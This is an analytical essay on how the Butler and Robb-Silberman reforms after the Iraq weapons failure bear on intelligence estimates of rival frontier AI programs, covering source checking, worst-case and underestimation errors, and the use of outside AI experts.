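# Intelligence Reform after the Iraq Weapons Failure and the Estimation of Rival AI Programs

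## What an intelligence estimate is and how it can go wrong

An intelligence estimate is a written judgment about something that outsiders cannot observe directly, such as a secret weapons program or a government's intentions. Governments ask for one when public information is not enough to settle a decision. In 2002 American and British agencies wrongly judged that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Both governments then changed how their analysts check sources, reason and write. The same agencies now have to judge a rival state's frontier AI program, an effort to build AI systems that are among the most capable in the world.

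### From collection to decision

An estimate starts with collection, which the U.S. Intelligence Community's *How the IC Works* divides into six kinds. Human intelligence comes from people. Overt collectors such as debriefers and military attachés, rather than spies, do most of this work, according to an older official page, *What is intelligence*. Signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications between people or between machines. Imagery intelligence comes from pictures, and geospatial intelligence ties pictures to places. Measurement and signature intelligence relies on physical traces, such as radiation from nuclear material or heat from a missile test. Open-source intelligence draws on what anyone can read or buy, such as newspapers, journals, commercial databases, and the internet.

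Some of these methods can cover more subjects than others. The Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), Britain's inquiry into the Iraq failure, usually called the Butler Review, describes the difference. Intercepts and human sources can provide information on any topic, including plans and intentions, because their information comes from people. Imagery mostly shows objects, so a satellite photograph of a data center will not show what the AI models inside can do.

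Raw reports then need checking. For human sources, the collecting agency has to ask whether the informant had access to what he describes, whether he understood it, whether someone is feeding him a story, and whether he wants money or wants to please. Reports often arrive second- or third-hand, and technical ones are easier to garble because people in the chain may not understand the subject. A tip about a new way of training AI models would carry the same risk.

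Analysis comes next, followed by assessment. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes most of the assessments that British ministers receive, compares analysis to finding and fitting together the pieces of a jigsaw. Assessment means trying to understand the whole picture with some of the pieces missing. One possible error is false confirmation. Suppose an agent reports that a factory has started up, and a satellite image shows trucks moving around it. The two reports agree, but the agent may have seen only the trucks, in which case the agency has counted one observation twice.

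In Washington, 18 organizations share this work. The American commission on the Iraq failure, chaired by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman, explained in the *Analysis* chapter of its report that the Defense Intelligence Agency serves the Pentagon, a State Department bureau serves the diplomats, and the Department of Energy's analysts know nuclear technology. The commissioners wanted to keep these units separate because they could then disagree. When the agencies need a joint view, the National Intelligence Council (NIC) drafts a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), their most authoritative joint judgment. The NIC works under the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who heads the whole community and whom the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* calls the "principal advisor to the President on intelligence matters".

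The present DNI, Jay Clayton, took office on August 3, 2026, according to the Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. On October 4 President Trump also put him in charge of a White House "Super Intelligence Force" meant to keep America ahead in AI, according to WBOI's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Clayton is therefore responsible for both American estimates of rival AI programs and a policy of beating them. The arrangement is too new to have a record, but it raises the risk of politicization, which means bending intelligence judgments, or their presentation, to suit a policy.

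The British intelligence system is smaller than the American one. The UK government's *National intelligence machinery* puts three agencies at the core of the system: the Secret Intelligence Service, which runs human sources; GCHQ, which intercepts communications; and the Security Service. Defence Intelligence, part of the Ministry of Defence, does much of the technical analysis. The Joint Intelligence Organisation drafts assessments from this material, and the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), a group of senior officials from across government, reviews and endorses them. One person heads the organisation and chairs the committee. The JIC issues a single agreed position. It may include alternative readings when the evidence is unclear, but it does not record who favored which, whereas American estimates can name dissenters.

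The policymakers who read intelligence estimates also help decide what they cover. In Washington, the president, the National Security Council and the major departments set the priorities for collection. In London, a JIC paper usually begins with a request from a policy department. This is appropriate, since an estimate should answer a question someone has. But the wording of the request matters, because a paper on how a rival might gain a decisive lead in AI differs from one on how likely that is, and a hurried reader can mistake the first for the second.

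### What intelligence cannot know

The Committee of Privy Counsellors considered incompleteness the most important limitation of intelligence, and added that an agency may be unable to tell what it is missing. Analysts also feel pressure to produce a coherent picture. They readily accept reports that fit the existing picture and hold reports that contradict it to a higher standard. As the committee noted, this is how perception normally works, so good intentions do little to prevent it.

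The committee also separated secrets from mysteries. A secret is a fact that somebody knows and hides, such as the number of missiles in a depot, and better collection can in principle uncover it. A mystery is a question that has no definite answer yet, such as what a leader would do in circumstances that have not arisen, which he may not know himself. An estimate of a rival's AI program has to deal with both, because the number of advanced chips in the rival's data centers is a secret, while what its government would do with a system far ahead of everyone else's is at least partly a mystery.

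### Worst-case error and underestimation

Analysts make a worst-case error when they treat the most dangerous possibility as the likely one and so judge a rival's program to be larger, more advanced or more threatening than the evidence supports. Whether a judgment is a worst-case error depends on how well the evidence supports it, and only indirectly on whether it is true. An agency that declares a secret breakthrough based on one rumor has made the error even if the rumor later proves right. If an agency weighs its evidence carefully but is fooled by an expert forgery, it has made a different mistake.

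Worst-case planning is different, and often sensible. A commander may issue protective suits before a battle without claiming that a chemical attack is likely, because carrying suits is a small burden compared with needing them and having none. The committee accepted that assessments for military planning may consider the worst case and require less proof than usual. It asked for this to be stated openly in such papers, and for the worst-case analysis to be kept out of papers that do not warrant it. The danger is that someone will summarize a planning paper without saying that it assumes the worst case, and the next reader will mistake an assumption for a finding.

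Underestimation is the opposite error: judging a program smaller, less advanced or less threatening than the evidence supports. Analysts often assume that what they have not seen, or cannot imagine, does not exist. Britain made this mistake with the German V-2 rocket in the Second World War. The country's main rocket expert looked at the object on the German test stands and said that it could not possibly be a rocket. He knew only solid-fuel rockets, and a solid-fuel rocket of that size was indeed impracticable at the time. The Germans had built liquid-fuel engines, on which Britain had no experts, and the assessors had not realized that they were asking the wrong man. Analysts could make a similar mistake about an AI program that gets its results by a method Western laboratories have not tried.

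Agencies tend to swing between underestimating and overestimating. The committee said it was well known that memory of past failures leads to overestimation the next time. It also found that people remember underestimates and forget overestimates, because they believe overestimates do less damage.

A made-up example shows why correcting for one error tends to produce the other. Suppose an agency examines 100 occasions on which a rival laboratory might secretly have built a model far ahead of anything public, and in 20 of them the laboratory really has. Analysts score each occasion from 0 to 10 on warning signs such as bulk purchases of chips, researchers who stop publishing, and a new guarded site. If they raise the alarm only at 7 or above, they catch 12 of the 20 real cases, miss 8, and raise 8 false alarms among the other 80. Embarrassed by the misses, they lower the threshold to 4. They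 now catch 18 real cases and miss only 2, but false alarms rise from 8 to 32. The share of alarms that are correct falls from 60% (12 of 20) to 36% (18 of 50).

This problem is much worse when real cases are rare. If only 2 of the 100 cases were real, the lower bar would produce about 39 false alarms and at most two true ones. Decisive secret leads are presumably rare, so this example may be more realistic.

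Moving the bar did not make the analysts in the example any more or less skilled. To reduce both kinds of error, they would need a better way of reasoning about the evidence they have, or evidence that more clearly separates the real cases from the others, such as a source inside the laboratory or a chance to test the model. Reducing both is a fairly strict standard for any reform of intelligence. A rule that only makes analysts more cautious about raising alarms will prevent some worst-case errors but cause them to miss more programs.

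Analysts should say how likely a threat is, and the officials who will answer for the response should decide how likely it must be before they act. Because missing a rival's decisive AI lead could be disastrous, a low threshold is probably right for some responses. Strengthening the defenses of one's own computer networks makes sense even if the threat is improbable, while bombing a data center would require near certainty. If analysts quietly raise their estimate because a miss would be terrible, officials who also fear a miss will count the same fear a second time. The division of roles is less clear in practice, because a busy minister may read any estimate as either an alarm or an all-clear.

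### What an estimate of a frontier AI program must cover

An estimate of a frontier AI program has to cover at least five things, and outsiders can see some of them far better than others.

| Component | What the estimate must establish | How visible it is from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Compute: chips and electric power | How much the program has, and how much of it goes into building new models | The most visible: big buildings, power supply and chip purchases leave traces |
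| Algorithms | How well the program's methods turn compute into capability | Partly visible in published papers; unpublished methods leave almost no trace |
| People | Who works on the program, and how good they are | Fairly visible through papers and job moves, until the researchers go quiet |
| Capability of the best models | What the strongest systems can do, unreleased ones included | High for released models that outsiders can test; close to nil for unreleased ones |
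| The government's aims | Whether the state seeks a decisive lead, and for what purpose | Speeches and budgets are public; real intentions are hidden or unsettled |

The computing hardware used to train advanced AI is hard to hide, mainly because there is so much of it. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the number of graphics processors used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 25,000 and cites expert estimates that a single frontier model could need millions of chips by 2030. It is harder to tell what the hardware is being used for, because the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers. Weapons analysts call this the dual-use problem. A chemical plant, for example, can make pesticide or nerve agent with much the same equipment.

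Analysts will therefore be tempted to infer the other components from compute. This would overstate the program of a rival that uses enormous data centers mostly for ordinary business, and could understate the program of a rival with modest data centers and unusually good algorithms.

The government's aims are perhaps the hardest component to estimate, and the Committee of Privy Counsellors gave a relevant warning about "mirror-imaging", the habit of assuming that other cultures share one's own practices and values. Many people in Silicon Valley openly pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches human performance on a wide variety of tasks. An American analyst could easily assume that Beijing wants AGI just as urgently. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, offers four readings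 of China's aims and settles on a messy mixture of all of them. It also raises the possibility that AGI's arrival will be "neither discrete nor observable", in which case there may be no single event, like a nuclear test, from which analysts can learn whether they were right.

### What a false belief could justify

Frontier AI makes a mistaken estimate more dangerous because some strategists expect the first state to reach AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. In a paper for RAND, a research organization that advises the US government, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that an all-out race toward AGI poses serious security risks for the United States, and that this expectation drives such a race (*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*). For a government that holds this expectation, a report that its rival is close to AGI would be a reason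 to hurry, and probably to spend less time on safety.

An estimate could also be used to justify an attack on a nuclear-armed state. A CNAS study recommends that the United States hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes the options considered by Jacob Stokes, who wrote the study: sabotage by physical infiltration or cyberattack and, as a last resort that he calls the most dangerous, missiles and bombs. Stokes wants Washington to start working out what intelligence would justify such steps, according to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, which cites the South China Morning Post. It seems reasonable to settle that before a crisis, but TechRadar asks how anyone would verify that China had AGI in the first place.

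A lead in building AGI may not be decisive. CNAS argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, since a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence, and might fail to do so cheaply enough to matter. An intelligence agency can help with that question but cannot settle it. The agency is responsible for estimating how close the rival is to AGI, and a government that already believes a lead would be decisive will act on that estimate. An underestimate can also do harm, because a government that wrongly believes its rival is years behind may leave its networks and forces unprepared.

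Each change that followed the Iraq failure can be tested by asking whether it would have stopped an agency from believing, on thin evidence, that a rival was about to gain a decisive lead in AI, and whether the agency would still have noticed a rival that really was.

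## The Robb-Silberman Commission and weak science and technology intelligence

President George W. Bush created the Robb-Silberman Commission in February 2004, after inspectors had failed to find the weapons that American agencies had reported in Iraq. Charles Robb, a former Democratic senator, and Laurence Silberman, a federal judge appointed by a Republican president, led the commission. Its members read classified files and compared what the agencies had said about Iraq, Libya and Afghanistan with what was later found there. They issued their report, with 74 recommendations, on March 31, 2005. Bush had not authorized them to examine how policymakers used the intelligence, so their findings mostly concern how analysts reached their judgments.

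The Robb-Silberman report is probably most useful to an agency judging a rival's AI program for its account of scientific and technical intelligence, the study of foreign research, engineering and weapons development. The commissioners thought U.S. intelligence agencies were bad at this kind of intelligence.

### Too few people who understood the science

Much of this account came from the Intelligence Science Board's *The State of Science and Technology Analysis in the Intelligence Community* (2004), a secret study that the CIA released in 2018. The board was a panel of scientists who advised the Director of Central Intelligence, who then headed all the intelligence agencies. The study concluded that the agencies' capability in technical intelligence was "not what it could be and not what the nation needs". The weakness was greatest in fast-moving technologies that private companies were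 developing for sale.

The board traced the problem partly to the end of the Cold War. Until then, nearly all the experts on missiles and submarines worked for one of the two superpowers, and American engineers could guess what the Soviets could build by considering what they could build themselves. By 2000 private industry was paying for 68% of American research and development. The important work in computing and biotechnology was by then commercial and spread over many countries, so analysts had to follow fields in which few of them had worked.

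The agencies could not easily say how many technical analysts they had. The board guessed that they needed only a modest increase, perhaps several dozen people. It worried more that the existing analysts were spread too thin, since very few of them, and often only one, really knew a given subject. A lone specialist's assumption can come to be treated as fact because nobody else is qualified to dispute it. If only one person at an agency understands how laboratories train AI models, the agency's estimate depends on that person's opinion, however many colleagues sign the paper.

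The board's clearest example concerned aluminum tubes that Iraq had tried to buy before the war. The CIA thought they were parts for uranium centrifuges, but investigators later concluded that they were probably for artillery rockets. The national laboratories had many nuclear weapons scientists with security clearances, and the board thought bringing several of them into the inner debate might have settled the matter. This may be too hopeful. The Energy Department's specialists disputed the CIA's reading in 2002 and lost the argument, and having the right experts doesn't help much if nobody is obliged to give their view extra weight.

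One of the board's concerns was what the commissioners called "Chinese technology leapfrogging", or skipping stages of development that other countries went through. The phrase appeared in a long list that also included biological attacks and global warming. The board called the list illustrative, so reading the phrase as a forecast of China's progress in AI would give the board too much credit. In a dissenting appendix, one board member recounted that a Chinese general had told an American researcher that China deliberately avoided copying the United States so that Americans would not recognize what they saw. The story is secondhand and could be a boast, but analysts who look for a Chinese copy of an American AI laboratory could easily overlook a program organized differently.

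The commissioners' own interviews supported this conclusion. *Analysis* quotes a senior administration official who called the agencies' work on foreign science and weapons "pretty poor" and "mediocre at best". The commissioners also found that analysts often described a foreign technology without relating it to the adversary's plans and strategy. An AI estimate with this fault might count a rival's chips correctly without explaining what its government wanted them for.

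### When the evidence is too thin to judge

The commissioners found that by far the most damaging weakness they had seen in tradecraft, or analysts' working methods, was the failure to conclude, when analysts should have, that they lacked enough information to make a defensible judgment. The supporting note refers to the chapter on Afghanistan, so the failure was not limited to Iraq.

Part of the explanation is that analysts hate admitting uncertainty and that their managers often rewarded them for the number of papers they wrote. Better reasoning cannot make up for missing facts. *Collection*, another chapter of the commission's report, states that a failure to collect information "turns analysis into guesswork".

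Suppose an agency has satellite pictures of a rival's new data center, shipping records for 100,000 advanced chips, and one secondhand report that the laboratory has built a model able to do AI research without human help. Engineers can use the records to estimate the rival's computing power and roughly how large a model the chips could train, but not to determine whether the reported model exists. The agency should say that its evidence on that question is too thin and list what would strengthen it, such as a second source with direct access or a sample of the model's work. Otherwise it will probably make the error of assuming the worst case, that the rival has already built whatever the chips make possible.

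But a hurried official may mistake "we cannot judge" for "unlikely". An agency could also come to overuse the phrase, since it is hard to blame anyone for a judgment they never made. The commissioners' finding therefore guards better against worst-case error than against underestimation. To guard against both, the paper also has to state what officials would lose by waiting for better evidence.

The shortage of specialists also made the failure to admit ignorance worse, because analysts need expertise to notice that evidence is thin. An analyst who does not know AI, for example, cannot tell how little a large purchase of chips proves.

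### The remedies

In Recommendation 12, the commissioners asked the DNI to appoint one leader for technical and weapons analysis across all the agencies, who would report regularly on the state of that work. They wanted the agencies to hire more analysts with scientific training and to let outside technical experts review their work. Such a reviewer reads a draft before policymakers see it and checks whether the science is possible and whether the evidence has another explanation. The commissioners also encouraged red teams, groups that deliberately argue against the prevailing view.

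Recommendation 6 proposed a long-term research unit under the National Intelligence Council, whose analysts would be protected from the demands of daily reporting. One analyst of Iraqi weapons told the commissioners that these demands had become so heavy that he stopped reading his incoming intelligence and relied on a junior colleague with no expertise in the subject to pick out what looked interesting. At least half the unit's staff would come from the agencies on temporary assignment, typically for two years. In AI, an estimate of a rival's best model is of little use after two years, but the unit could do slower work that daily reporting leaves no time for, such as establishing how reliably analysts can predict what a model can do from chips and electricity.

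Recommendation 4, the most ambitious of the three, was that the agencies fund at least one largely independent not-for-profit research institute. It could pay top experts more than the government usually did, and because it would serve every agency, it would be harder to suspect any one agency of hiring an expert to support its own view. The commissioners suggested that the DNI might want several institutes, so that competition would help keep each from falling under the agencies' influence. They also conceded that the best expertise on some subjects may naturally lie outside the agencies, and gave the example of economists at the Federal Reserve and in private companies, who probably understand current markets better.

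The Science Board had preferred to bring the experts into the agencies. Leading scientists from commercial and government laboratories would work beside the analysts for about two years, then return to their old jobs with their clearances intact. When the board raised the idea with congressional and White House staff, the response was "overwhelmingly positive, even embarrassingly so". CIA staff also liked it, provided that someone else found and cleared the people. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, called such rotations a proven way to improve technical knowledge.

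The agencies already consulted outsiders, but haphazardly. One partnership had completed 95 projects in four years on what seems a modest budget of roughly $2 million to $2.5 million a year. Yet an analyst working on bioterrorism had no way to learn that another office had just commissioned a paper from the expert he needed. The board also warned that outside scientists were less likely to "think diabolically" about misuse, or to understand foreign cultures well enough to ask the right questions.

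The dissenting board member wanted to go further. He argued that judgments about technological threats should come mainly from the country's scientists, perhaps under the president's science adviser, and that secret intelligence would serve mostly to narrow them down. He admitted that an estimate that starts from what is technically feasible can exaggerate a threat and sometimes understates it. This is a real danger with AI, because a good engineer can work out what a rival could do with 100,000 chips, but without intelligence from inside the program, the estimate may contain only that upper limit.

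### What the agencies did, and what later reviews found

In June 2005 the White House endorsed 70 of the 74 recommendations. The National Intelligence Council set up a unit for long-range analysis. The agencies also gained the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds risky research into new intelligence methods. The Science Board supported its creation in a second report in 2006. But according to the Federation of American Scientists (2011), the board also found in that report that neither the agencies nor the scientific establishment had offered "viable strategies" for making better use of science in intelligence.

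By 2013 the DNI's office had a National Intelligence Manager for Science and Technology, who was supposed to appraise scientific developments worldwide. This position looks much like the leader Recommendation 12 had asked for. That year a panel Congress had set up to examine the agencies' own research programs published its *Report of the National Commission*. The panel found that the manager's office paid too little attention to private industry, where many advances were happening. It also found that the agencies were making only a "limited effort" to learn what adversaries intended with their research, especially nonmilitary research. It asked for a dedicated team on foreign science within a year and a corps of part-time researchers from companies and universities. Robb and Silberman had requested much the same things eight years earlier, which suggests that appointing a leader had achieved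 less than they had hoped.

For the next review, *The China Deep Dive* (2020), House Intelligence Committee staff read thousands of assessments, interviewed intelligence officers for hundreds of hours and visited more than a dozen parts of the intelligence community. The committee concluded that the agencies had not adapted enough to a changing world shaped partly by China's rise. It blamed their long focus on counterterrorism, which had weakened their ability to study powerful states. It also listed AI among the fields in which Chinese advances cast doubt on American superiority. The review is good evidence that the agencies had neglected China, but weaker evidence about their AI expertise. In the same year, the committee's technology panel published *Rightly Scaled, Carefully Open, Infinitely Agile*, on innovation in the agencies. According to CSIS, the second of its five recommendations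 was "getting the people right".

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it. In its March 2021 report, the commission recommended that the intelligence community have a chief technology officer and that its agencies be ready to use AI by 2025. The commission was mostly concerned with analysts using AI in their own work. An agency can become very good at using AI to translate and sort documents and still have nobody who can judge a foreign laboratory's training run.

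Recent signs are mixed. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for more intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects and told federal agencies, including the intelligence agencies, to make recruiting leading AI researchers a priority. Evidently the administration thought the government had too few. A month later Tulsi Gabbard, then DNI, announced that she was closing the Strategic Futures Group, the part of the National Intelligence Council that wrote its long-range *Global Trends* reports. The closure removed some of the capacity for long-term research that Recommendation 6 was meant to protect. A House intelligence bill in the current Congress would abolish the advisory boards of two agencies that depend heavily on technology, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the National Reconnaissance Office. Neither step concerns AI directly, but together they would leave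 less room for outside advice and long-term research.

The agencies do not publish how many AI specialists they employ, so outsiders cannot tell whether the shortage is easing. These reviews looked at staffing, organization and effort, but did not measure whether technical estimates had become more accurate. Reviewers assigned to look for gaps will usually find some, and the Science Board acknowledged that nobody could calculate how many technical analysts the country needed. Still, it seems significant that panels with different members and purposes kept describing the same weakness for 16 years.

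### Borrowing experts from AI companies

Most of the people who know how to build a frontier AI system work for a handful of private companies, so an agency that wants competent peer review will have to ask some of them. A researcher who has trained large models knows how often training runs fail, how much computing goes into abandoned experiments, and which published claims other laboratories have reproduced. Such a researcher could keep an analyst from assuming the worst by pointing out that a supposedly secret breakthrough is a well-known trick, or from underestimating a rival by pointing out that a dull-looking technical paper deserves attention.

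Their employers, however, have a commercial stake in how the government sees the rival. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the American lead over China was narrow and shrinking, in a submission that also sought relief from state AI laws and freedom to train on copyrighted material. Nvidia sells the chips that Washington restricts, and in May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the export controls a failure that had spurred Chinese competitors on. Either company may be right, but both described China's strength while asking for, or standing to gain from, a particular policy. A company could also gain from understating the rival's strength, for example to reassure investors that its own lead is safe. The bias need not be dishonest, because people who compete with a laboratory every day may think about it too much.

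A hypothetical example shows how this affects an estimate. Suppose an agency collects 200 rumors of Chinese breakthroughs, of which 20 are true. A disinterested expert endorses 16 of the true rumors and 36 of the 180 false ones, so 31% of the rumors he endorses are true (16 of 52). An expert whose employer benefits from alarm endorses 19 of the true rumors and 108 of the false ones, so only 15% of the rumors he endorses are true (19 of 127). An agency that treats him as disinterested will therefore think a breakthrough he endorses is about twice as likely to be real as it is. But his dismissals are more reliable than the disinterested expert's. Only one of the 73 rumors he rejects is true (1.4%), compared with four of the 148 the disinterested expert rejects (2.7%). The agency should therefore give an expert's judgment more weight than usual when it hurts his employer's case.

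The agency can use this only if it knows what each reviewer stands to gain, including shares in his company and the job he expects to return to. The Science Board's two-year rotation handles conflicts of interest poorly because it sends the expert back to his old employer. The independent institute handles them better, although it would struggle to match what AI companies pay. The agency can also choose reviewers with opposing interests, such as one from a company that wants tighter chip controls and one from a company that wants looser ones, and add academics and scientists from the national laboratories. If they all agree on a technical point, commercial interest is an unlikely explanation.

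Shared training might still explain why reviewers agree, and training alone misled Britain's rocket expert about the V-2. Researchers at the leading American laboratories use similar methods and often move between the same few employers, so five of them could easily agree and all be wrong about a Chinese program that works differently. At least one reviewer should come from outside that group.

The choice of questions matters as much as the choice of reviewers. "Could these chips train a model of this size in three months?" is a technical question whose answer another engineer can check. "How close is China to a decisive lead?" requires the reviewer to combine engineering with guesses about Chinese policy, on which he is no expert, and his company's interests can influence the answer far more easily. Analysts should answer the second question themselves, using the reviewers' answers to the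 first as one part of the evidence.

Secrecy limits the use of outside reviewers. A reviewer from a private laboratory would see what the government knows about a competitor, information worth money to his employer. Many good AI researchers are foreigners, and the 2013 commission noted that the citizenship requirement for security clearances already kept the agencies from using some of the best scientists in the world. An agency can partly avoid this problem by removing the secret details and asking about a hypothetical cluster of chips, but the reviewer then cannot judge whether the underlying intelligence makes sense.

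## The Butler Review and changes to Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee

The Butler Review appeared on July 14, 2004, more than eight months before the Robb-Silberman report. Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, chaired the five-member Committee of Privy Counsellors that conducted it. The members read several hundred JIC assessments of Iraq going back to 1990 and compared them with the underlying secret reports, including those analysts had rejected, and with what inspectors found after the invasion. They also read the government's policy papers, which gave them a wider view than the American commissioners had. They found no deliberate distortion and no sign that JIC members had bent their judgments to suit their departments. The errors they found came mostly from ordinary working habits, which could easily recur in an estimate of a rival's AI program.

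### Few sources, weakly checked

The Secret Intelligence Service (SIS) had five main human sources on Iraq's weapons, and two of them supplied about two-thirds of the reports it circulated in 2002. Its agents generally had no inside knowledge of the weapons programs. One of the two dominant sources was reliable on some matters, but on weapons stocks he could only repeat what he heard from well-placed contacts in Baghdad. The other relayed claims from a new informant with links to opposition groups, and SIS seriously doubted those claims when it rechecked them after the war. In July 2003, SIS also withdrew two reports from an untried source after losing faith in the chain of people behind them. The supposed original informant denied supplying the information.

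A refugee had told a foreign intelligence service about mobile laboratories for making biological agent, but SIS could not question him until after the war. The reports that reached London contained an important technical error. The laboratories he described would have produced a slurry, which does not keep as long as dried agent and is unsuitable for stockpiling. If SIS had known this, it would have lost its main evidence that Iraq held recently made biological agent.

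Two of the main sources still seemed reliable after the war, and they had given a less alarming picture of Iraq's weapons than the others. Two sources are too few to prove a rule, but an agency could usefully list its sources on a rival's AI program, noting how alarming each one's reports are and how well the agency has tested that source. If the most alarming reports come mainly from the least tested sources, the overall picture has less support than the number of reports suggests.

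Part of the trouble was organizational. Until the mid-1990s, the SIS officers who checked the quality of reports worked independently of those who produced them. To save money, SIS then merged the two functions into teams, each under a leader responsible for its output. Two witnesses told the committee that this had weakened the checking. SIS often gave the checking posts to junior officers, who were less able to challenge a colleague's prized agent. The head of SIS mostly blamed a shortage of experienced staff. He said the service had designed a tougher procedure for evaluating sources by 2001, but lacked the people to apply it to every case while it was trying to expand its coverage of Iraq. In a scare about a rival's AI, ministers would likewise demand more reports, and the service would have less time to check each one.

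SIS also kept a crucial report from the people best able to judge it. The report, issued on September 11, 2002, relayed the untried source's claim that Iraq had accelerated its production of chemical and biological agent, and only a few senior officials saw it. Brian Jones ran the branch of the Defence Intelligence Staff that studied such weapons, and his analysts were objecting that the evidence did not show Iraq was still making chemical agent. His managers told him that a report he could not see justified the stronger wording. The committee concluded that Jones had been right to object and that his experts should have seen the report.

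The same agencies did much better against A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold nuclear technology abroad. By July 2002 the JIC had concluded that his network was central to Libya's nuclear weapons program. In October 2003 the authorities diverted a ship bound for Libya and found centrifuge parts on board. The Butler Review attributed this success above all to an early decision that the agencies' working-level staff would share all information, however sensitive. The investigators could also trace shipments, companies and bank accounts. A rival's chip purchases would leave a similar trail, but its AI methods mostly would not.

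### How worst-case figures became accepted judgments

The committee's estimates of Iraq's chemical stockpile show how a worst-case figure can become an accepted judgment. In November 1990, shortly before the first Gulf War, the JIC relied on a single report to put the stockpile at 15,000 to 22,000 tonnes. It soon abandoned that figure. Analysts instead estimated that Iraq's plants could make 3,000 to 5,000 tonnes a year and assumed that every plant had run at full capacity for two years, which gave 6,000 to 10,000 tonnes. Iraq later declared that it had made only 3,859 tonnes over the whole program, put 3,315 tonnes of this into weapons, and used about 80% of those weapons in its war with Iran. That would have left roughly 1,200 tonnes. United Nations inspectors could not fully verify Iraq's figures.

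The committee thought the calculation reasonable for commanders about to send troops into battle, and the original paper stated its assumptions. But after May 1991, JIC papers used such figures without explaining that they were worst-case. Analysts who compared these figures with Iraq's declarations would naturally have concluded that Iraq was hiding the difference. That conclusion seemed safe because Iraq really was lying about other things.

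The same thing happened within weeks with Iraq's missiles. The JIC had estimated before the war that Iraq had about 700 ballistic missiles, and Iraq fired somewhat fewer than 100. On April 17, 1991, the JIC wrote that Iraq might have up to 600 left, "but probably less", and called this a worst-case estimate. On May 9 it used that estimate to declare itself "confident" that Iraq had substantially under-reported its missiles. By January 1992 it had reduced its estimate of hidden Scuds, Iraq's Soviet-designed missiles, to about 100.

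An AI estimate could easily go wrong in this way. Suppose analysts count 200,000 advanced chips in a rival's data centers and, to give planners an upper limit, assume that all of them are training new models. The next paper leaves out the assumption and reports 200,000 chips in training. The rival then truthfully declares that it uses 60,000 for training and the rest to serve customers. Anyone comparing the two figures will conclude that the rival is hiding 140,000 training chips.

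Some analysts also required Iraq to prove its innocence. In 1990 a single informant of unknown reliability claimed that Iraq had turned plague into a weapon. The Defence Intelligence Staff still called plague "probably available" to Iraq in March 2003, although the committee saw no intelligence to support this. Officials explained that nothing had categorically ruled out the original report. Hardly any evidence could have done so, and the claim could therefore stand indefinitely without new support.

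This suspicion began, understandably, after inspectors discovered in 1991 that Iraq could have built a nuclear weapon by 1993, at least two years earlier than the JIC had thought before the Gulf War. But in August 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected and said that no chemical stocks remained, the JIC judged a significant hidden stockpile unlikely. Its suspicions then grew again, despite little reliable new intelligence, because Iraq kept obstructing inspectors and could not account for all its materials.

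The committee thought the JIC's nuclear assessments were much better than those on chemical and biological weapons. In its nuclear papers, the JIC considered alternative explanations, corrected earlier mistakes openly and often told readers how good the sources were. However, a 2001 paper gave too much weight to two secondhand reports about nuclear scientists. Nuclear programs are also easier to assess because the dual-use problem is less severe for them than for chemical, biological or AI programs.

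### The explanation nobody examined

Sir John Chilcot, who had sat on Butler's committee, later chaired a much longer inquiry into the whole war, which reported in July 2016. According to the Iraq Inquiry's *Executive Summary*, the JIC relied too heavily on Iraq's past behavior to judge what it was doing in 2002, and never considered whether the threat of invasion might have led Saddam Hussein to change course. Middle East Eye's *Chilcot report on intelligence failings by the UK government* quotes the criticism that no one at any stage examined the hypothesis that Iraq might no longer have the weapons.

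In his public statement for the Iraq Inquiry, Chilcot described an "ingrained belief" among policymakers and intelligence officials that Iraq had kept some chemical and biological capabilities, wanted to preserve and enhance them, and could hide its activities from inspectors. The last belief made the others hard to disprove, because an inspection that found nothing could count as evidence of successful hiding. A belief that a rival runs a secret AI laboratory could become just as hard to disprove. Analysts can reduce this danger by writing down in advance what they would expect to see if the laboratory did not exist.

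Chilcot's inquiry also found that the JIC should have corrected Prime Minister Tony Blair by telling him that the intelligence had not established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still making chemical and biological weapons, according to Thornton's *Chilcot report system under strain*. The inquiry said SIS should have promptly told its main readers when it began to doubt important sources. The Conversation's *Chilcot scolds Britain's intelligence community for its role in the Iraq War* reports that the inquiry also criticized Sir Richard Dearlove, then head of SIS, for personally pressing for the use of intelligence on chemical weapons production that nobody had properly evaluated.

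These findings are compatible with Butler's view that departments did not distort the assessments. An estimate can be wrong without anyone applying pressure if analysts and ministers share a mistaken belief.

### What the government changed

In March 2005 the government set out its response to the Committee of Privy Counsellors. The main changes were as follows.

| Weakness | Change announced by March 2005 |
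|---|---|
| Officers who checked sources worked under the people producing reports | SIS appointed a full-time senior officer to oversee the quality of reporting, and revised its management lines |
| Weapons experts did not see a crucial report | SIS and the Defence Intelligence Staff agreed a procedure for showing sensitive reports to more people |
| Worst-case figures lost their labels | The JIC would normally present the most likely case and clearly label any worst case |
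| Old judgments persisted without new evidence | Analysts had to review past judgments and evidence when drafting |
| A staff of about 30 had little time to challenge conventional views | The staff would grow by about a third and gain a team to review and challenge drafts |
| Analysts lacked a proper career path | A Professional Head of Intelligence Analysis would advise on careers, methods and training |
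| Some committee members outranked the JIC's chair | The next chair would have experience of dealing with ministers at a very senior level and be "demonstrably beyond influence", so probably in a last post |
| Readers could not see how thin the evidence was, or who disagreed | Each assessment would describe its evidence, and the chair would note dissent when members could not agree |

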